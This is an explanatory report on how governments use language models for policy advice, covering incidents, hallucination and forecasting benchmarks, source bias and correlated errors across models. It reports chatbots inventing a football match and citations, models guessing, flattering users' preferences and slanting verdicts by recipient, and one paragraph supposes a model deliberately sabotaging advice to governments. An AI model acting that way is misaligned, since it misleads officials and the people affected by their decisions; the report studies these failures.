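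DOGE built a tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without, which it labelled "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out the description of the service. The model also had to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, with no information about the staff. It misread prices too, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands. At least two dozen of the flagged contracts had ended by the time of the report, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said that employees reviewed every contract before cancelling it, so nobody outside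 can tell which ones would have survived without the label. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the code, told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone to run it and simply follow its output.

DOGE's tool for selecting federal regulations to rescind looked for rules that no statute requires. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations. An employee there said the tool had flagged correct wording as a misunderstanding of the law. Even when applied correctly, the test is a poor one, because Congress often leaves details to agencies, and a rule can be lawful and useful without being required by statute. There is no public evidence that an error by the tool led to a repeal.

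In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in Britain advised a local safety group on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a match in Birmingham. The police report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, and the group excluded the fans. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told members of parliament that his force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected himself and said the match had come from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. He retired within days. The way the police handled Copilot's answer was more at fault than the software. Once someone had copied the answer into an intelligence report, the safety group could not tell it from something an officer knew. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the advice and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, so the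 fans might have been excluded even without Copilot.

### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world. The formula that his administration published contained two terms for how prices and demand respond to a tariff, but it set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so have no effect. After the administration halved the result, this was left:

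tariff = ½ × (imports from the country − exports to it) / imports from it

No country's tariff rate was below 10%. In 2024 the United States bought about $237 million of goods from Lesotho and sold it about $3 million, so the deficit was 99% of imports. Lesotho, one of the world's poorer countries, got a 50% tariff, among the highest.

Soon after the White House announced its tariffs, observers found that several chatbots gave much the same formula as the one it had used when asked how to eliminate trade deficits, according to AlgorithmWatch. Their answers also included warnings that the formula was simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch calls the claim that chatbots influenced the policy "admittedly unprovable", and the White House credited its own economic advisers with the calculation.

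How much the match proves depends on how likely officials were to choose this formula without a chatbot. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 30% belief that they had consulted one, and thinks that officials who did so would have settled on the formula 80% of the time. If officials working alone would have chosen it 40% of the time, the match should raise her belief to 46%:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

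If they would have chosen it only 5% of the time, her belief should rise to 87%. Nobody knows the true percentage, but it may well be high, because dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest calculation one can do with trade statistics. The observers also questioned the chatbots after seeing the tariffs, and could word their questions to get the answer they expected. Prompts from before the announcement could resolve the question, as they did for the humanities grants, but none has become public. If a chatbot did suggest the formula, this would be by far the most consequential case of AI policy advice so far.

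### An error that AI found

In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that searches legislation for mistakes. The tool flagged a flaw in gambling legislation that the usual checks had missed. The flaw let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state some €2 million a month, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

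We can't tell from one success how many false alarms the tool raises, but even a high number would be acceptable for this task. Suppose it raises 200 false alarms for every real error, and a lawyer needs half an hour to dismiss each one. Finding the casino error would then take about 100 hours of work, which would cost far less than even one month of lost tax. The lawyer can also verify each alarm by reading the text. The danger is that parliament's lawyers may start to read less carefully when the tool flags nothing.

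### Which errors get noticed

| Case | How far the error went | Evidence of AI use | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Draft for public comment | Inferred | Journalists |
| Deloitte, Australia | Published review | Admitted | A researcher |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland | Published report | Admitted for some citations | Journalists |
| US children's health report | Published report | Traces in web addresses | Journalists |
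| US teen pregnancy rules | Conditions for grants, now blocked | Inferred | A lawyer for the other side |
| US humanities grants | More than 1,400 cancellations | Prompts and testimony | Grant holders, through the courts |
| US veterans' contracts | Some flagged contracts ended | Code, and the engineer's admission | Journalists |
| US housing regulations | Recommendations to officials | Internal documents | An employee, through a newspaper |
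| West Midlands Police | Fans excluded from a match | Denied, then admitted | Journalists and members of parliament |

In six of these nine cases, the error included something that did not exist, such as a study, a quotation or a football match. That proportion reflects how people find errors more than how often language models make them. Anyone with a library catalogue can show in a few minutes that an article doesn't exist, and the result is beyond dispute. Showing that a recommendation was wrong is harder, because a critic needs to know the subject, obtain the advice and estimate what would have happened without it.

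Suppose that in one year 100 government documents contain an invented source and another 100 contain a plausible but mistaken recommendation from a model. If outsiders expose 30% of the invented sources and 1% of the mistaken recommendations, the public record will show 30 scandals about sources and one about a recommendation. A minister who relied on that record would have her staff check footnotes, but she would still miss a slant like the one in AlgorithmWatch's test with two politicians' offices.

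Known failures may become rarer even if the advice doesn't improve. If newer tools look up their sources, they will invent fewer studies, but a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from 67 real articles. With fewer invented studies to spot, critics will find careless work harder to detect.

Errors that officials catch themselves rarely become public, which makes governments look more careless than they are. The British civil service's chatbot, Redbox, closed without a known scandal of this kind. Either its users made few serious mistakes with it or nobody outside government could find them, and the published figures don't show which. Secrecy can also make governments look more careful than they are. All of the incidents come from countries where journalists can publish leaks and citizens can sue. None come from the United Arab Emirates, whose cabinet has given AI a larger formal role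 than any of those countries' governments have.

As of early December 2026, no public evidence connects a language model's advice with harm on the scale of Robodebt, which affected hundreds of thousands of people. The best-proven case of harm is the cancellation of humanities grants, which affected about 1,400 recipients, though DOGE would probably have cancelled most of those grants anyway. The tariffs affected far more people, but the role of chatbots in them is unproven. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have used language models widely for just a few years. A scheme that began on a model's advice in mid-2025 and lasted as long as Robodebt would end in late 2029.

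## How good is the policy advice that current models give?

The known incidents show that AI advice can be wrong, but not how often. To estimate the error rate, researchers need questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and a ministerial submission involves several kinds of question. A model drafting a submission on the rent ceiling has to state facts, such as how many tenants claim housing benefit. It also has to weigh studies of earlier ceilings, forecast how many households will fall into arrears, and recommend a figure. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so an official who has checked its facts still knows little about how reliable its forecast is.

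### Facts, and admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a quiz called AA-Omniscience on subjects that include law, health, business and the social sciences. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its best-known result is the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. The actual definition is:

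hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. In the autumn 2026 results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right, but its scores imply a hallucination rate of around 57%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's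 GPT-6 Astra in September, on an earlier version of the quiz.

The best kind of model for a ministry depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would get about 790 right and 120 wrong. A hypothetical, more cautious model might get 500 right and 20 wrong and leave the rest unanswered, for a hallucination rate of 4%. Fable gives 290 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer probably does less harm than that when an analyst looks everything up, but it could easily do more when a minister repeats the figure in parliament.

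The differences probably come largely from how developers train their models. If a developer rewards right answers and treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", the model will learn to guess, because guessing can only help. Penalising wrong answers makes a model decline to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2025) found the same divide a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led its ranking because it seldom guessed, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did because of their higher accuracy. Developers can also change the rate quickly. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, although its accuracy had risen only modestly.

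A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. Still, the models have improved a great deal overall. In November 2025 the best model gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The best net score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

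The quiz measures recall, which matters most when an official asks a chatbot a question without giving it any documents. A tool that searches official statistics first should make fewer recall errors, but it then has to interpret what it finds.

### Reading the evidence

Testing how well a model weighs evidence is harder, because experts often disagree about the right answer. Researchers can instead change a detail that should not matter and see whether the model's assessment changes. AlgorithmWatch did this in the two experiments described earlier. A model's verdict on AI regulation changed with the recipient's party, and its rating of an argument for nuclear power changed with the argument's supposed source.

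The wording in the email experiment partly encouraged the model to change its verdict. The prompt told it to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", and each email began with the office's own worries about regulation. But officials are likely to write such prompts, since AlgorithmWatch found that government guidance and training often advise them to add context, such as the name of the minister who will read the briefing. The pattern did not hold in every case in these small tests, and sometimes the model pointed out that the user was asking it to support a particular assumption.

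The philosopher Michele Loi, who co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's study, gives its technical details in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The paper describes 26 test conversations from the winter of 2025–26 with two models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In each, an automated auditor asked the model to rate a short policy argument, then usually presented the same text again under the names of various politicians, think tanks and campaign groups. The ratings never changed in eight of the conversations, but they varied by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one about Swiss politics.

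Claude Sonnet 4 gave inconsistent reasons for its scores. It marked one argument down because the source was unexpected and marked another up for the same reason. Both arguments concerned the "debt brake", a limit on government borrowing in Germany's constitution. An argument for keeping it scored 0.65 without a source but 0.58 when attributed to a foundation close to the Social Democrats, which the model said would normally want more public investment. An argument for reforming it rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets.

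These conversations were a weak test, because the model saw its own earlier ratings and may have adjusted the later ones to contrast with them. Loi therefore ran a larger, preregistered study with separate requests. He collected 2,976 ratings from six systems, including the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy, each attributed either to the anti-war group CODEPINK or to the College Republicans.

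| Argument | From CODEPINK | From College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The rating must depend on the combination of source and argument, because the difference between the sources changes by 0.301 from one text to the other. If the model simply rated the Republicans higher, that difference would be about the same in both rows. If the civil rights text were simply better written, both of its ratings would be higher by the same amount. Loi thinks the most likely reason is that the model gives a lower rating to an argument that doesn't fit its supposed author, though he did not separate this from other explanations, such as the group's expertise. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six systems, showed no such effect larger than 0.05, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol both did in some German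 and Swiss comparisons.

Loi objects that the models merge three questions into one number: whether the source really said this, how far to trust the source, and how good the argument is. A minister would learn more from three separate answers. Loi does not conclude that models should ignore sources. If an anti-nuclear group really does endorse nuclear power, that is informative because the endorsement goes against the group's interests, and if the attribution looks false, an official would want to know that too.

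How scientific a source looks also strongly affects models' answers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models on sets of four sources that disagreed, and measured how much the answer changed when each source changed its position. Equal weighting would give each source 25% of the influence. A source that only stated its claim had 25% or less. When it also presented a valid method and valid statistics, its share rose to between 77% and 92% in some tests on marketing and public health. A documented study deserves more weight than a bare claim, but at 92% the other three sources share the remaining 8%. A lobby group that could afford one well-presented study might therefore outweigh three tenants' associations that had only described their members' experience.

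Other results are more favourable. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested whether models rate an answer more leniently when told that they wrote it. The models rated such answers slightly higher, but they corrected wrong answers in all 209 matched comparisons, whoever had supposedly written them. Mistakes in advice on rent policy are seldom as clear as these were, and the ratings changed most on contested arguments with no agreed answer.

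### Forecasting events

Forecasting is the easiest part of advice to score fairly, because the tester can wait and see what happens. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

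In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model tested, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* It mentions that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction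 markets.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The humans made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to adjust for the different questions that AI systems have answered since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. The institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

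Another objection is that, on market questions, ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast made by other people. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of tests, none had reliably done better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. An entrant could therefore have done very well by copying the price. A housing ministry that wants to forecast next year's rent arrears has no market price to copy.

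The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a comparison with people who answered the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots both answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to fuel prices. The score for a yes-or-no question is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

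In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%. In early 2026 Metaculus found an average of −1.25, which corresponds to 59.3%, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. The professionals had three days for each question. The bots ran on models that developers have since replaced, and most of the best bots used the same model, GPT-5.4, so they may well have shared some errors.

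A ministry can reasonably use such systems to forecast whether inflation will exceed 3% by spring. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI is strongest where data are plentiful, as in weather or finance, and weaker at geopolitical judgement. But these tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a minister needs to know what her decision would change. A model could predict next year's arrears almost perfectly by extending the trend and still be unable to predict whether a higher ceiling would reduce them.

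### Forecasting what a policy will do

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Researchers measure this most reliably with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment. Comparing a model's forecast with a trial's result therefore directly tests how well the model can predict a policy's effect, which is the skill a minister needs.

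The first results came from surveys. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of many different Americans in 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects, then compared the simulated answers between the groups in each experiment. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, but only 0.07 for the slightly older GPT-3.5.

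Forecasts can correlate highly with actual results and still be seriously wrong. If three programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is double the true effect. In later work, Hewitt's group found that GPT-4 systematically exaggerated effects. A minister could use such forecasts to choose between programmes, but not to decide whether the best one was worth its cost.

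Field trials, which change people's circumstances instead of asking them questions, were harder for the models of that period. *The AI interviewer* and *Simulating Public Opinion* both report that GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments in economics. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that the model did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West. Some of the correct answers may have come from memory, because the model could have read about the experiments in training.

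The weakness outside the West is consistent with a smaller study of risk-taking. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to predict how people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing had chosen between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate when the researchers wrote the prompts in Chinese, the respondents' everyday language. All of these results come from models that are no longer current.

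The best recent evidence comes from the economist Eva Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She used only studies whose first results appeared after a model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorised them. She gave each model the researchers' preregistered plan and asked it to predict the size of each effect without internet access. Of the 39 studies she found, 37 were randomised. The other two examined real policies, a ban on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. After checks on how well each question matched a published result, 36 studies and 1,459 questions remained.

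To compare different outcomes, Vivalt expresses errors in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast 862 effects from 21 studies. She compared its forecasts with two simple ones: that a policy has no effect, and that it has the average effect found in the other studies.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
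|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other studies | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |
| No effect | not given | not given | 0.040 |

If tenants' arrears have a standard deviation of £500, the model's average error is about £49 per tenant, compared with £61 from using the average effect in the other studies as the prediction. That is a useful improvement, but for a national policy affecting a million tenants, an error of £49 each would total £49 million.

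The errors are also substantial relative to the effects, most of which were modest in these studies. Assuming no effect gives a mean squared error of 0.040, and GPT-6 Astra's forecasts reduce this by just under half. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, because those with few participants measure their effects imprecisely. In the studies where Vivalt can subtract this noise, the forecasts remove about 62% of the squared error. A few badly forecast studies account for much of what is left.

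The models were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Only the oldest, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, as its ranges contained the result 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally came with larger errors, so officials can use the width to decide which forecasts to test in a trial before the government acts on them. This is more useful than advice that sounds equally sure of everything, but officials may not see a range unless they ask for one.

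Models therefore seem accurate on field trials as well as surveys, at least on trials like these. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions but dropped most of them because they could not be matched to a result in the published papers. Those that remained came from carefully planned studies with detailed descriptions, and models tended to do better when the description was longer. A minister's proposal may be two pages long and change twice before it becomes law. A trial also has little effect on the rest of the economy. If 500 tenants receive more housing benefit, rents in their city hardly change, but if every tenant does, landlords may raise rents and absorb part of the money. Vivalt's results do not show whether a model can predict that.

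Vivalt's study also doesn't include human forecasters, so it can't show whether a ministry's own economists would have done better. She argues that the model only has to beat them, because for many decisions no trial exists and officials have to guess anyway. The earlier studies, in which experts forecast survey experiments about as well as GPT-4, make it plausible that the model would. But a ministry's experts may have studied local housing policy for years, and on that subject they might still do better than GPT-6 Astra.

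### Recommendations

A recommendation combines forecasts with a judgement about what matters, so there is often no single correct answer to check it against. Suppose one rent ceiling saves the government £60 million and puts 10,000 households into arrears, while a higher one saves £40 million and puts 4,000 into arrears. The lower ceiling saves £20 million more but puts 6,000 more households into arrears, a saving of about £3,300 for each extra household. Recommending it implies that keeping a household out of arrears is worth less than that. A minister might disagree with that valuation even if both forecasts are perfect, but she couldn't tell from the recommendation alone that this was the source of the disagreement.

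Testers can still judge how well a brief is argued. The Australian National University's *AI has policymaking potential, but it can't brief a minister* describes an early exercise at the university in which students used ChatGPT to write briefs for a government minister. The students found that the text read well but contained hardly any analysis. One asked ChatGPT to verify statistics it had added and learned that they were made up. Another asked for a progressive version of a brief and got the same text with forms of the word "progressive" added 27 times. For the conservative version, ChatGPT removed that word and put "conservative" in its place 18 times. The students knew that ChatGPT had written the briefs, which may have made them harsher. Today's models are also far better.

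The fairest test is a blind comparison, in which experienced officials judge briefs by people and by models without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis runs a related test of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor, which means its work would be preferred about 63% of the time if the scale works like chess ratings. Its analysis was better but its presentation was worse, so an official who judges briefs by their polish might have picked the older model. The test doesn't compare either model with a civil servant. Fourie and colleagues think drafting is perhaps what models do best in policymaking, but this is their opinion and not a test result.

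Sycophancy is especially harmful in a recommendation, because the person asking often already has a preference. There are signs of progress. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models moral questions along with an opinion they had not previously favoured, presented as the user's view, another AI's view or their own earlier judgement. Older models adopted the opinion far more often when it was presented as their own. These effects were much smaller in the five newer models. But once a model had adopted the opinion, it often defended it against a counter-argument. A ministry whose chatbot stores past conversations should be careful, since the model could later treat a hasty answer as its own considered position.

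Political slant can be more specific than a general lean to the left or right. Loi recounts an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which an AI system's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when no author was given and 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The system's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. A foreign ministry that asked it to assess a Chinese dissident's essay could get a badly distorted answer, even if a standard political questionnaire revealed nothing unusual. Loi's own studies also found no consistent preference for one political side. The slant depended on the topic, the source and the model, so a ministry can't correct for it by shifting every answer slightly left or right.

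All of these distortions can arise unintentionally. More alarmingly, a model could deliberately slant its advice to a government because training gave it an unintended goal or because someone tampered with it. Developers that publish risk reports on their models have generally judged such sabotage very unlikely with present systems, but they have not ruled it out. They are assessing their own products, and tests might not reveal a model that distorts only its most important advice.

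A small, consistent slant would also be hard to find in a ministry's records. GPT-6 Astra's squared error of 0.021 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.15 SD. If someone had shifted all its forecasts by 0.03 SD in favour of landlords, it would take roughly 95 independent forecasts with known results before the average shift stood out from ordinary error by two standard errors:

(2 × 0.146 / 0.03)² ≈ 95

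A housing ministry might need decades to make that many comparable decisions. Even then, the record would show only that the forecasts favoured landlords, not whether the bias was deliberate.

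## Do errors cancel out when governments consult several models?

A minister who distrusts one model's forecast can ask two other models, and disagreement among the three may reveal a slant in one of them. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the extra forecasts add less information than they seem to. A related problem arises when many governments consult the same model. Economists and computer scientists worked out the theory of that problem before ChatGPT existed.

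### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both employers can have good reason to choose the algorithm and still end up with worse staff than if neither had used it.

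Suppose two cities each need a housing economist, and one of the three applicants is outstanding. A city's own panel ranks her first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time, second 23% and last 12%. The two panels judge independently, but the algorithm gives both cities the same ranking. A city's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Other city uses the algorithm | Other city uses its own panel |
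|---|---|---|
| This city uses the algorithm | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| This city uses its own panel | 42.7% | 44.5% |

Each city does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it. Each then has a 44.0% chance of hiring her, compared with 44.5% if both had used their own panels. If the algorithm ranks her last, both cities miss her, whereas a second panel would have looked at the remaining applicants afresh and might have noticed her.

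The theorem holds only under certain conditions. For example, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. This isn't so under one standard statistical model of ranking, where sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small, about 4% in one and 0.2% in another. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed for a broader version of the model that employers who choose freely get at least half of the best achievable total value, provided that every ranking method is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one.

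Cities compete for economists but not for rent ceilings, so the theorem applies to policy mainly where governments want the same scarce thing, such as an investor or a vaccine supplier. For rent ceilings, the greater loss may be that cities learn less. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that a single shared algorithm tends to favour familiar options over uncertain ones that would yield new information. If twenty cities ask one model and all adopt the ceiling it suggests, none will find out what a different ceiling would have done.

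### The same people failed everywhere

A person whom one institution misjudges can often try another, unless they all misjudge her in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this risk by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would overlap for 1% of people. If they actually overlap for 4%, the ratio is 4.

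Bommasani and colleagues trained small prediction models on German credit records and US census data. Some sets of models learned from the same records, others from separate samples of the same data. The two kinds of sets had nearly identical error rates, but the models with shared records usually misclassified more of the same people. An auditor who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. In the census data, the overlap in errors was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by group could miss it too.

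Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on celebrity photos, the failures of models that started from a common base overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. In tests on text, the overlap was greatest when developers left the base model unchanged and only added a simple classifier on top. Two ministries that build on the same language model will not necessarily fail the same people, then, but this experiment used models far smaller than today's.

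Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market with real CVs. Twenty employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure may overstate the models' errors.

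Hedden and Raghavan reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm among employers changes who is left jobless but not how many people are. This is a good answer for hiring but a weaker one for benefits, because a welfare agency can pay everyone who is entitled. Separate systems can also wrong the same kinds of people. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS were unrelated, yet both led to false accusations against people with irregular work. If a language model has a similar blind spot, it could affect a ministry's advice on housing, tax and employment at once.

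### How similar are the models' mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models shared a company or design. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option could mislead both models, and a mistake in the answer key could make matching correct answers count as shared errors.

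The overlap can be larger still in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A justice ministry that followed the majority of all 15 would have done worse than one that asked the best model, although the second ministry would have needed to know which model was best.

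Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 when Spiro excluded the questions where this seemed likely. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters.

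The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share misjudgements. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who knew the true chance of every event would make identical forecasts, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had misjudged anything. Part of the 0.77 likewise comes from chance outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted. The three models are also well behind today's best.

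Ross and colleagues, whose simulated market appeared earlier, measured the overlap in a way that avoids this problem. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaged five answers from each model per scenario. They then removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained, and compared what was left across models. The correlation rose with the models' general capability, and a shared provider did not explain it. The evidence is only suggestive, because seven models make just 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. They did not test why the correlation rose, but suggest that better models may find the same patterns in overlapping training data, or that training on human preferences may push models towards the same answers.

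Studies disagree on how much switching companies helps. On Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images, found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between families. A ministry that buys its second opinion from a different company may therefore avoid some shared errors, but most are likely to remain.

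### How much is another model worth?

The correlation can be turned into a number of advisers. If n advisers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging this many independent advisers would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This follows from the variance formula for the 1,000 caseworkers. For Spiro's three models, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2.

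| Correlation between errors | 3 advisers | 9 advisers | Unlimited advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If each model's forecast of the number of households in rent arrears is typically off by 3,000, averaging three forecasts with independent errors would reduce the typical error to about 1,730. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging would reduce it only to about 2,760.

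The middle row matches a real panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for humans. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Since the sentences were often ambiguous, some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

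Kohli found that when all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right about 63% of the time. A ministry could therefore use disagreement between models as a reason to investigate further. It should not treat agreement as near-certainty, as it could if the models' errors were independent, because nine models this accurate would then almost never agree on a wrong answer.

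*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, similar to those a ministry needs when it has no good data. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them removed the random variation but left the bias. The biases of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. In three of the four comparisons, averaging across the models hardly reduced the bias.

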